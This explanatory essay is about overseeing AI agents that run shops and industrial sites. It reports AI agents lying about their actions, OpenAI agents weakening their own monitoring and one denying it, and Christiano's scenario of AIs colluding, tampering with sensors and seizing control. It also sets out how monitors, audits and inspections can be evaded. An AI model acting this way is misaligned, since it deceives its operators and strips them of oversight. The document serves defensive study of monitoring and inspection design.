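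People at Andon Labs could still read almost every exchange with a customer, but not everything the agents wrote to one another or in their reasoning. Other AI models therefore monitored the agents for misbehavior. To save money, Andon Labs showed these monitors only a short stretch of messages at a time, and they often could not tell whether a statement was true. A monitor can recognize a threat or an insult from the text alone, but it would have to check with the supplier to judge a statement like "Your order arrives on Tuesday".

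Andon Labs also gives its agents a place for private notes and tells them that nobody else can see the notes, but the company monitors them. Like the secret signal in the tank example, this test works only while the agent does not know about it. The practice is now public, so future models may learn about it from their training data.

### AI managers and human staff in 2026

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the vending experiment grew into AI-run shops and cafés within a year. These businesses have human staff, who can compare the AI manager's decisions with what they see on site.

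At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff answered that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches made with fresh tomatoes. The baristas eventually put Mona's strangest purchases on display for customers, on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

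Ordering the eggs was a mistake, not a deception, and the purchase record was presumably accurate. A remote supervisor would still have learned very little from it, because 120 eggs is a sensible order for a café. The baristas noticed the problem at once because they would have had to cook the eggs, but in an automated kitchen it might have gone unnoticed until an egg exploded.

At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI manager called Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written the attendance policy but forgot it, and somebody had to tell it to look the policy up. More seriously, the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that Luna lied about what it had done in the store.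 An AI generated the summary in that entry, so it is weak evidence for the details.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

The shop agents gave false accounts, but the people around them could still see what was happening. In October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

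OpenAI's agents were doing internal coding work, and the company did not consider these incidents its most severe, Reuters reported in *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The cause of the incidents is still unknown, according to Zorz's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

A harmless cause would be reassuring about the agents' aims, but the operators would still be without the monitoring. Suppose a plant's managers tell an AI to finish a production run without interruptions, and it turns off a safety monitor because the monitor could interrupt the run. The AI may not be trying to hide anything, but the operators would then see less of what it does. If they asked about the monitor and the AI falsely denied turning it off, they might look for a fault elsewhere.

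OpenAI could call the agent's denial false only because it had other evidence of what the agent had done. A plant also needs such evidence, in a record that the AI cannot change. What the AI is permitted to do matters too. Google's operators can override the cooling AI, and the local system enforces its limits however the AI interprets an instruction. That protection is missing when an agent can edit the settings of its own monitor.

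Monitoring also depends on what a model reveals. Some models reason internally and show only their actions by default, so Andon Labs instructs its agents to write a summary of their reasoning. The company acknowledges that more capable models could probably still conceal their real motives.

Concealment of that kind would defeat one of the few checks that worked on Andon Labs' agents. The agent's written reasoning revealed that it had invented the pricing team. If the model had reasoned silently, the only evidence would have been four plausible names. Written reasoning is still not independent evidence, because the model being monitored produces it.

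None of the agents that Anthropic, Andon Labs and OpenAI described was running an industrial plant. The agents' false statements show that AI agents can mislead the people who supervise them, but not how often agents running pumps or furnaces would do so, or whether any already have. A successful deception at a plant might not be recorded as one. Staff might blame it on a contractor's mistake, as staff at the smaller Polish heat plant first did with the sabotage there.

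## Paul Christiano's scenario of factories no one can check

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published a short story about an economy run by AI systems, in which people can no longer tell what the factories are making. The story proves nothing by itself, but it rests on an argument about measurement that researchers have partly tested.

### The story

AI systems start by running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and by designing new factories and the robots that work in them. Investment grows rapidly, and at first people can follow what is happening. Then the designs become so complicated that engineers can no longer say what the robots on a factory floor are doing, or why one robot design is better than another. Companies therefore stop training AI systems to produce designs that look good to people and instead train them on results, such as whether the products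 sell.

Some of the systems cheat. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports excellent quarterly results that don't correspond to any revenue. In a war game, drones let the other side take a city as long as the reports from the city still look good.

People find out about the cheating and respond sensibly, and it seems to stop. They penalize AI systems for frauds discovered later, check reports against satellite images, audit the auditors, and install so many cameras that tampering with one would show up on the others.

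But machines build the new sensors, and AI systems run the new audits. Industrial districts appear in thinly populated areas, mostly to make parts for more automated factories. Chief executives rely on AI assistants to explain their own companies to them. Anyone who wants to know whether a factory is making household goods or weapons has to ask another AI. When people take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of machines they do not understand. They can trace a part through the supply chain without learning what it is for.

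Finally, the AI systems seize the sensors. They exploit weaknesses built into the equipment, cut communications, take over data centers and fill the records with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and no report of trouble arrives.

At Taum Sauk, the superintendent could look over the reservoir wall and see that the water was too high. Christiano's inspectors can also see the factories directly, but this does not help them because they don't know what a properly run factory would look like.

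### What Christiano assumed

Christiano did not present the story as a forecast. In it, making AI safe is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those scales. He expected a better outcome mainly because people would probably have more time to solve the problem, with AI systems helping them. The story takes about three years from the point where the world becomes strange, while his guess was anywhere from three to 30 years.

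The story also assumes that the AI systems still want what their training rewarded, namely results that people will judge to be good. Christiano called this one of its least realistic parts. Systems that had learned an unrelated goal would probably turn on people sooner, and adding sensors might do less to restrain them.

Five years later, in *Returning to ARC*, written when he resumed leading the group in 2026, Christiano estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

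### Two ways to get a good reading

Suppose a company rewards an AI system whenever a tank's gauge reads 62 percent. The AI can fill the tank to that level or falsify the reading. Both earn the same reward because the reward depends only on the reading, so changing the reward for a given reading cannot favor filling the tank over falsifying the gauge. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, use the term "measurement tampering" for cases in which an AI falsifies several measurements at once so that a job looks done when it is not.

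Penalties for tampering help only as far as people discover it. Ignoring the cost of the tampering itself, it pays when

chance of discovery × penalty < cost of doing the job properly

If repairing a leak costs 10 and the penalty for being caught tampering with the gauge is 1,000, the AI does better by tampering when the chance of discovery is below 1 percent. Adding a second gauge that raises the chance from 0.5 percent to 5 percent makes repair the better choice, but it also gives the AI a reason to look for a way to falsify both readings.

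In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers, Christiano (2023) described two lessons an AI might learn from getting a low score for a clumsy deception. It might learn to stop deceiving people, or it might learn which deceptions people catch and avoid only those. Both lessons fit the training equally well, and Christiano did not know which one an AI would learn.

In the talk, Christiano listed deceptions in order of ambition. An AI might flatter the person judging it, write code that breaks the tests meant to check it, or create false logs. It might replace the program that engineers use to log in to a server, so that anyone investigating remotely would find nothing wrong. At the extreme, it might disempower people altogether, so that nobody could ever correct the score. He thought AI was fairly unlikely to progress steadily through these stages, because a capable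 AI would realize that half measures get caught. If so, a quiet period after a few early scandals would be weak evidence that the problem had gone away. He stressed that these outcomes were speculative, with probabilities in the tens of percent.

Tampering can also build up. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that agents that rewrite their own supporting software carry each change into the next round, so a falsified check can persist and later changes can compound it. A factory whose machines build the next factory's sensors could pass on a fault in the same way.

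### The diamond in the vault

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and an AI predicts what they will record over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay there or whether someone will tamper with the cameras to make it look that way. The predicted video looks the same in both cases, but an AI that can predict the video from a tampered camera may well have inferred that someone will tamper with it. In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the task of getting an AI to report such knowledge and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

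One obvious approach is to ask the AI questions that people can check and reward it for correct answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that this cannot guarantee honesty. As long as the examiners are right, an AI that reports what it believes gives the same answers as one that works out what the examiners would believe and tells them that. Training that judges only the answers can therefore produce either kind. Their answers differ only on questions that the examiners would get wrong. At a factory, the second kind of AI could be truthful about every pump the inspectors understand and tell them whatever they would expect to hear about the rest.

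If the examiners also make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, the AI scores higher by repeating those mistakes than by telling the truth. Friedl and colleagues show that every sufficiently capable AI will then do so. The first theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it establishes only a risk of dishonesty. It also does not rule out training methods that examine what happens inside the AI.

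ARC is pursuing that option. Ordinary camera footage is consistent because it shows a real place, while somebody has to design faked footage to be consistent. Because the causes differ, the AI's internal calculations may differ too, and a program might detect the difference.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses prime numbers to explain how this could fail. Fermat's test for whether a number *n* is prime picks a smaller number *a* and checks whether

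*a*ⁿ divided by *n* leaves the remainder *a*

Every prime passes this test, and nearly every other number fails. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice of *a*. Someone who knew only this test could not tell 561 from a prime, however honest they were. Mathematicians did not find better tests until the 1970s. An AI might likewise have learned an internal test for "the factory is running safely" that a tampered sensor also passes. It could not warn anyone about the tampering, because it could not tell the two cases apart.

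ARC guessed there was a 20 percent chance that different causes can always be told apart in a way that would rule out sensor tampering. In 2026 Christiano gave the group about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

### Tampering detectors in 2025 and 2026

Roger and colleagues turned the diamond example into a test for language models. They generated thousands of short computer programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault. Three checks then measure how shiny and how hard the contents are and whether they include something labeled a diamond. In one program, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and altered code makes the other two checks pass. They trained detectors on 5,000 programs without tampering and 20,000 unlabeled ones. In a tenth of the unlabeled programs, the diamond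 was gone but all three checks passed. The best techniques beat simple ones on most of the study's four datasets, but did not match a detector trained on the true answers, which would not be available for a real factory.

Two years later, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for unusual activity inside two models they had trained to answer some questions with a faulty rule of thumb. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score .5. One detector averaged .94 on the first model but only .79 on the second, and many scores for the second model on tasks other than arithmetic were close to chance. They concluded that such detectors might be useful when little is at stake. Neither model was trying to deceive anyone, so even the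 better score is weak evidence that a detector would catch an AI that was.

There is some evidence that the information exists inside the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a model's internal signals helped predict whether its claims were true, even when its text was misleading. However, the tests of methods for extracting hidden knowledge have been too easy. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier models trained to withhold information revealed it after some prompting or unrelated training, so success with those models proved little. Finke and colleagues trained a model that resists much better, which gives researchers a harder test but not a solution. In 2026, Anthropic still listed the problem among alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

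The result that carries over most directly to a factory's reports concerns people who falsely claim to have trained an AI model. *SciCheck* (2026) considers a cheat who takes statistics from a genuine training run and adds noise of the usual size to invent the rest. Detectors that saw only the submitted statistics scored at most .56, barely better than guessing. This is the same weakness that lets a replayed recording pass for live readings at a plant. The remedy in *SciCheck* is to spot-check parts of the run. If a share *s* of the run is fabricated and the checker picks ten parts at random,

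chance of missing the fabrication = (1 − *s*)¹⁰

A checker who examines ten parts at random has an 11 percent chance of finding no false ones if a fifth of the run is false, and an 82 percent chance if only a fiftieth is. This calculation assumes that checkers can recognize a false part when they see it, which Christiano's inspectors cannot do.

### How fast factories could outgrow their inspectors

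In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what happens when robot factories can build more robot factories. They expect three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace the workers, and eventually very small machines do the building. Factory workers could still notice something odd in the first stage, but the second would remove them just as growth accelerated.

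Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for the second stage starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that went into more buildings and machines, industry would double in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management might cut this to one year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because fruit flies and rats can multiply that quickly. This is the weakest part of what they describe as a rough note, because fruit flies can multiply without the mines, smelters and chip plants that industry needs to grow.

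*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reached a similar figure with a different method. Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and calculated that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in under two years once construction delays are included. The first doubling would take several years because the economy would start with so few robots. Both estimates assume AI that can do essentially all human work, and Binder considers current systems far from that.

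Purely for illustration, suppose that inspectors can now visit every factory once a year and that the number of inspectors doubles every five years.

| Factories double every | Factories after ten years | Share that inspectors can visit each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 3.2 times as many | 100% |
| 2 years | 32 times as many | 12.5% |
| 1 year | 1,024 times as many | 0.4% |

Random visits would help if misconduct were widespread. If a fifth of all factories are doing something wrong, ten visits have an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether there are a thousand factories or a million. But ten visits have only a 1 percent chance of finding a single secret weapons plant among a thousand factories, and a 0.001 percent chance among a million.

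A government could slow construction to a pace that inspectors can match. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. If inspection were the remaining human task, it would not hold industry back at first, but it would later become the main constraint, and the pressure to hand it over to AI would be enormous.

### Land, energy and materials

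A secret industrial base built from nothing would probably be detected, because factories need land, power lines, roads and deliveries of metal, all of which satellites can photograph. Electricity would also limit how fast the base could grow, since generation takes about four years to double in Binder's model.

In Christiano's story, people approve the factories, invest in them and watch them go up. But they don't know what the machines inside are for, and a satellite image of a roof can't reveal their purpose. Inspectors could compare the materials entering a plant with the products leaving it, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium, but that works best when they know which materials matter.

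One reader objected that a car is still a box with wheels and an engine, so an AI would have few places to hide a weapon in one, especially if independent suppliers made the parts. This objection is good for products that people buy, use and take apart, but weaker for machines that only other machines use. Binder expects a fast-growing automated economy to produce mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories. Another reader expected that reports on each machine's performance and cost would be enough. Christiano answered that this was exactly the kind of understanding to fear. People who know a system only by its results may train away the near misses and so turn them into full catastrophes.

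### AI systems that report one another

In his talk, Christiano accepts that when a single AI misbehaves, other AI systems will generally oppose it or alert people. The danger comes when many systems have the same flaw. He compares the situation to a revolt, which can settle into either of two stable patterns. Either each AI behaves because it expects the others to stop it, or each joins in because it expects the others to do the same. A war could shift the systems from the first pattern to the second by making it harder for people to notice and correct problems, and so could a few early defections that encouraged more.

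Christiano told readers that the AI systems in the story are not all on one team and compete constantly in ordinary ways, such as marketing rival hamburgers. But many of them could separately prefer a world in which people are deceived, so they would not need a secret agreement to deceive people.

A reader asked why an inspector AI would not earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano replied that it would, if it could explain the danger in terms people understood. The story therefore needs a plan that does not look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. The plan might depend on interactions among computer systems that nobody can follow, or on experiments too expensive to run. Christiano called this one of the main ways the story is more pessimistic than his own view.

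In the story, people train some AI auditors to be skeptical, and these always report a problem that they cannot demonstrate. Others always report that all is well. An auditor that raises the alarm whatever the factory is doing provides no evidence, much like the leak alarms at Marshall once the controllers had an innocent explanation for them. *Returning to ARC* repeats the concern that people may be unable to tell an AI assistant that has found a real threat from one that is raising a false alarm.

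People can also come to rely on a monitor too much to question it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering analysis, describes a hypothetical AI that screens online chats for bomb threats. The AI alters a conversation to make its verdict look correct, and the human controllers do not correct the AI because they depend on it to monitor the chats.

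ARC is more hopeful about using AI to strengthen sensors than the story suggests. Defenders would only need to judge whether a particular set of records might have been tampered with, not build a sensor that detects every revolt, and they could reject anything that looked odd. ARC also finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. Its main worry is that the most capable AI systems might still be disposed to tamper, with only the defenders' physical advantage preventing them. One mistaken assumption could then undo the protection.

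### Whether people could stop building

For much of the story, people could still shut the new factories down, or leave them idle while experts worked out what they do. People keep the factories going because any country that stopped alone would fall behind militarily. A reader suggested an international agreement to halt the technology until people understood it better. Christiano did not think this was infeasible, and said it might be the easiest way to avoid the outcome.

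Binder is more doubtful, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, the profits would be huge, and a two-year lead would mean four times the production. Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting. By 2026 Christiano also thought that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very challenging, and more likely to fail than succeed, even with dramatic evidence of the danger.

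A narrower rule might be easier to agree on. Countries could keep their automated factories but refuse to approve designs that human engineers cannot explain. This would sacrifice some efficiency, as Bainbridge accepted when she recommended computers that work by methods people can follow. Rivals would still be tempted to cheat, but they would gain less from it than under a complete ban.

### The software route

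An AI may not need factories to do serious harm. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate mental work before physical work, and software to improve faster than industry can grow. Software can also be copied in moments, while a factory takes months or years to build. Most of the deceptions in Christiano's talk involve logs, tests and servers, and even his factory scenario ends with the seizure of data centers.

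Factories still affect how much an AI could do without people. An AI that controlled only software would depend on human workers to keep its power stations running and replace its chips. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could make the danger arrive sooner. Physical inspection could help delay the point at which an AI no longer needs people, but an inspector in a factory would be unlikely to notice an AI altering records in a data center elsewhere.

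## Nuclear safeguards as a model for physical inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that countries which have promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes are not secretly taking some of it for weapons. Safeguards have to work even if a plant's operator and its government work together to deceive inspectors, so they are probably the best existing model for inspecting a site whose own reports may be false. IAEA inspectors have an advantage over the inspectors in Christiano's story because they know what they are looking for.

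### Accounts, seals and visits

Safeguards start with an account of the material, which works like a shop's stock count.

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,000 kg and ships 6,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 590 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. The operator measures these amounts, and inspectors check them with their own measurements.

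An operator who had stolen the 10 kg could still make the account balance. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several methods, such as overstating shipments, replacing fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant during the inspection. Inspectors therefore combine tools that are hard to defeat with the same trick. A dummy fuel assembly may look right on camera but give off the wrong radiation. A seal shows that someone has opened a container, although it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Short-notice visits leave operators less time to borrow material. Inspectors also compare the building with its drawings during construction, because a hidden pipe could carry plutonium past every instrument.

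The IAEA also has to decide how much missing material matters. For plutonium the threshold is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. How soon inspectors need to notice a loss depends on how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming everything else is ready. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the deadlines in the last column below. The IAEA can relax them for countries it has examined more thoroughly.

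| Material | Amount that matters | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA's deadline for detecting diverted separated plutonium is longer than the time needed to make it into weapon parts, so inspectors could meet the deadline and still raise the alarm too late. The IAEA accepts that it cannot give absolute assurance, and relies partly on the risk of early detection to deter governments.

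An unstaffed site would need deadlines based on its own dangers. At Buncefield, petrol began to spill two and a half hours after the display froze, so monthly inspections would have been too infrequent to help. Monthly visits make more sense against slow misconduct, such as an AI system gradually stockpiling parts that nobody ordered.

### Instruments and inspectors at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan is designed to dissolve up to 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year in nitric acid and separate out the plutonium and uranium. It began handling radioactive fuel in 2006, but its owner has repeatedly postponed its completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). The lessons below therefore come from building and testing the inspection system rather than from years of full production. Radiation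 makes some rooms inaccessible once the plant is running, so inspectors have to rely on instruments there, much as a remote operator does.

*Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (2007), by Durst, Therios and colleagues from US national laboratories, describes the system. Automatic instruments monitor the liquid in 92 tanks, and a network of neutron detectors tracks the plutonium powder made from it. In all, more than 50 measurement systems and about 70 camera systems produce about 2 gigabytes of data a day.

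These instruments can measure how much liquid a tank contains and how dense it is, but not how much plutonium is dissolved in it. Rokkasho has inspectors on site at all times, and they take samples about every ten days to measure the plutonium. They analyze the samples in a laboratory at the plant, which the IAEA shares with Japanese inspectors. Cipiti, McDaniel and colleagues studied whether a cheaper optical instrument could replace some of this laboratory work, but considered it too imprecise for the most important tanks. Durst and colleagues concluded that nobody could monitor a reprocessing plant remotely without a better way of measuring concentration inside it.

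Roughly, the instruments monitor for changes between samples, and the inspectors check that the liquid is what the operator declared. The inspectors also have to maintain the instruments. They must visit the equipment for many tasks they could otherwise do over a network, because the design of the shared data system limits what the IAEA can do remotely.

Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, say the inspectors' data system should have no physical connection to the systems that run the plant. They give avoiding disruption to production as the reason, but the separation also makes the data harder for the operator to alter. Sealed enclosures protect the instruments, and special conduit shows whether anyone has tampered with the cables. Inspectors can also compare neighboring tanks, since liquid that leaves one should arrive in another. The Japan Atomic Energy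 Agency's *Contributions to Safeguards and Further Efficiency* describes similar protection for tank gauges at an older plant in Tokai.

Another IAEA rule would be useful with AI systems. The operator normally has to declare its figures before seeing the inspectors' measurements. An operator who knew the inspectors had measured 590 kg could simply declare 590 kg. Likewise, a company could make its AI report a tank's level before any independent reading reached the AI. The AI could still lie, but it could not adjust the lie to match the reading.

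Johnson and Ehinger considered the cost of safeguarding a plant as large as Rokkasho beyond the IAEA's means. The IAEA therefore shared some instruments with the government and the operator, but most of these had little built-in protection against tampering, and adding it later raised costs significantly. Johnson and Ehinger concluded that the IAEA might do better to own its instruments outright where it can. Even so, Chew, Emmer and colleagues describe extensive use of shared, unattended instruments at a fuel factory under construction next to the plant.

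The earlier inspectors become involved, the easier it is to make room for their equipment. According to Whitlock (2024), designing a plant with inspection in mind is voluntary. At Rokkasho, the IAEA began planning years before construction, but it could not yet specify all its requirements, and the operator's contracts made design changes difficult.

### The limit set by measurement error

Even if nobody steals anything, measurement errors will make some plutonium appear to be missing. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in the account. An alarm set at 1.645σ goes off falsely 5 percent of the time. A real loss has to be another 1.645σ above the alarm level to trigger it 95 percent of the time.

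smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect = 3.29 × σ

Lyman applies this to Rokkasho, using a 1990 analysis by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Miller assumed an error of 1 percent of the plutonium passing through the plant. At full capacity, the plant handles around 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, so σ is about 75 kg. The smallest reliably detectable loss in a yearly account is then 246 kg, more than 30 times the amount that matters.

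Taking stock more often reduces the error in each account, because less material has passed through since the last one. By the same formula, and assuming steady production, a monthly account could reveal a loss of about 20 kg and a ten-day account a loss of about 7 kg. Durst and colleagues report that Rokkasho's planners doubted that monthly accounts could reveal a loss of 8 kg, so they chose intervals of seven to ten days and added the tank monitoring. But the formula is too optimistic for short periods, because the plant keeps running between full stock counts and the operator has to estimate the plutonium in pipes and evaporators, where it can't be measured.

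A patient thief could also take 2 kg every ten days, or 73 kg a year, without the loss standing out in any single account. Adding the accounts together would probably expose the theft if the measurement errors were random, since they would partly cancel out. But if a gauge always read slightly high, its errors would add up along with the losses, and the total might be inconclusive.

Lyman thinks such plants should not operate without much stronger assurances, and in 2005 had seen no report claiming that Rokkasho could meet the IAEA's goals. Johnson and Ehinger expected the system to succeed, but they also recognized that accounts would not be enough. They describe continuous monitoring of the process as the system's "center piece". Monitoring can reveal that liquid has left a tank at an unexpected time, even when the amount is too small to show up in the accounts.

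### Choosing which machines to inspect

Most unstaffed sites contain equipment that inspectors can examine one piece at a time. Suppose a warehouse has 200 robots, and the AI system that runs it has secretly reprogrammed five of them. Inspectors have time to examine 20 robots, which they choose at random.

Let *N* be the number of robots, *d* the number altered and *n* the number examined. The inspectors could draw C(*N*, *n*) different samples, of which C(*N* − *d*, *n*) contain no altered robot. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every altered robot.

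chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

chance with 20 checks = 1 − C(195, 20) / C(200, 20) = 0.41

The inspectors would therefore probably find nothing. They would need to examine 90 robots, nearly half the fleet, to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one.

| Altered robots out of 200 | Chance that 20 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
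| 1 | 10% | 190 |
| 5 | 41% | 90 |
| 20 | 89% | 27 |

Inspectors don't know in advance how many robots are altered. They have to decide how many would be dangerous and plan for that number, as the IAEA did with its 8 kg of plutonium. If a single altered robot could cause a disaster, sampling is a poor safeguard.

These figures assume that an inspector always recognizes an altered robot. If inspectors recognize one only half the time, 20 checks have about a 23 percent chance of success, and a 95 percent chance requires 181 checks. This calculation also assumes that each failure to recognize an altered robot is independent of the others. If the inspectors do not know what the alteration looks like, they will probably overlook it in all five robots, and examining more robots won't help. Inspectors would recognize alterations much more reliably if they could compare each robot's program with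 a reference copy of the correct one, stored where the AI cannot change it.

Repeated visits help too. If inspectors can reliably recognize an altered robot, checking a new random sample of 20 robots every month would give them a 96 percent chance of finding one within six months, as long as the AI left the alterations in place. But the AI might restore the original programs before each visit, just as an operator might borrow plutonium for an inspection. If it controls the gate cameras, it will see the inspectors' car. To prevent the AI from restoring the programs, inspectors could disconnect the robots from the network before entering and read each robot's memory with their own equipment.

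The software that runs the site must also have no part in choosing the sample. Rokkasho has a related weakness, because its sampling equipment can draw from only a few tanks at once and inspectors have to schedule samples well ahead. Johnson and Ehinger call this a serious limitation for a system that depends on short-notice random checks.

### Shutdown circuits without software

A company can also limit what an AI system can do between inspections. A hard-wired shutdown stops a machine through an electrical circuit that doesn't depend on software. In a tank, for example, a float could rise with the liquid and open a switch that cuts power to the pump. The pump would stop even if an AI showed a false level on the display.

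This could have prevented the collapse at Taum Sauk, where the backup probes were physically separate from the faulty sensors but software controlled whether their signals stopped the pumps. If the probes had stayed at their original height and either one could still have stopped the pumps, the last pump would have stopped when the water was about a foot below the lowest part of the wall. If the circuit had been fully hard-wired, making the pumps wait for both probes would have required rewiring it, although someone could still have raised the probes.

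The equipment can cost much less than the unnecessary stops it causes. A company that loses production every time a wave touches a probe will be tempted to weaken the protection, as Ameren's consultant did at Taum Sauk. Somebody also has to visit the site to test the circuit. Buncefield's separate high-level switch was useless because its installers had left off a padlock, and a realistic test might have revealed this before the tank overflowed.

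Hard-wired circuits protect only against dangers that engineers can express as a limit on something like level, pressure or temperature. An AI that used a factory's machines to make the wrong product could stay within every limit. It must also be safe to stop the equipment. Cutting power to a pump that fills a tank is usually harmless, but cutting power to one that cools a chemical reactor could cause the accident the circuit was meant to prevent.

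### Meters outside the AI's reach

At Natanz, an independent speed sensor with its own cable and display could have exposed the attack on the centrifuges' rotors. It would have shown the machines slowing almost to a stop while the control room's screens still showed a normal speed. The engineers could not have learned the cause from the sensor alone, but the mismatch would have given them a reason to suspect the control system instead of their fragile rotors.

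An AI system can falsify many digital readings at once, which used to be hard for people. At a small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, inspectors copied down events for 25 tanks from the paper strip charts that recorded the plant's operations. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, point out that the operator would have needed great effort to falsify several charts consistently. The charts also let inspectors see the state of the plant at a glance, without searching a database. A few paper recorders wired directly to their own sensors might help at an unstaffed site for the same reasons, although someone would have to collect the charts.

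A company that owns its site could install meters more easily than the IAEA, which needed the operator's cooperation to get space at Rokkasho. It also would not need 50 measurement systems if it measured only a few quantities that are hard to fake, such as the total power supply, the main tank levels and the weight of every outgoing truck. Each meter would still need calibration, protection from tampering, and someone to compare its readings with the AI's reports. Supervisors could check that a meter is live by secretly causing a disturbance, like the random drain valve in the earlier tank example.

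Gauges with different owners can still share an error. During testing at Rokkasho, air bubbles collected under metal sheaths in the tank where the operator first measures the dissolved fuel, and the pressure gauges gave false readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great expense. A second gauge in the same tank could have had the same error, no matter who owned it. Taum Sauk had a similar problem, where all three sensors moved with one loose pipe.

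Meters also don't help if nobody reads them. Durst and colleagues found that Rokkasho's cameras already produced more footage than inspectors could review accurately and on time. The automatic analysis of the tank data was also incomplete, so inspectors had to process much of the data by hand. A company would be tempted to give this job to an AI. If the company used the same AI that runs the plant, the meters would no longer be an independent channel.

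### Accounts of energy and materials

Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, provides the best evidence that nuclear accounts can reveal problems other instruments miss. A pipe feeding a measuring tank leaked for about nine months in 2004 and 2005. About 83 cubic metres of liquid, containing 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, escaped into the building. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning. The first sign of a problem came when the nuclear accounting department noticed that less material had arrived in the tank than the reactors had supposedly sent.

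The accountants noticed this only eight months after the leak began, and confirming it took another month. Yet four years earlier, the plant's owner and European inspectors had described its near-real-time accounting as "fully operational". Lyman found no indication that the European inspectors, who had their own access to the plant's data, had noticed the leak sooner.

The same approach could work at an ordinary factory. If a plant buys 100 tonnes of aluminium, ships 80 tonnes of parts and sells 12 tonnes of scrap, 8 tonnes should remain on the premises. An AI secretly making extra parts would have to explain where the metal went. Supervisors would need the suppliers' invoices and the weights of outgoing trucks from sources the AI could not alter.

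Electricity is harder to hide than metal because a meter at the site boundary records all the power coming in from the grid. But supervisors have to compare the reading with an estimate of how much the declared work should have used. Suppose a factory uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year and the error in that comparison is 1 percent. By the formula above, an unauthorized activity could use up to 3.29 million kilowatt-hours a year before supervisors could reliably detect it. That is a constant load of about 375 kilowatts, enough to run a lot of machinery. At a smaller site with the same percentage error, less electricity could be diverted without reliable detection.

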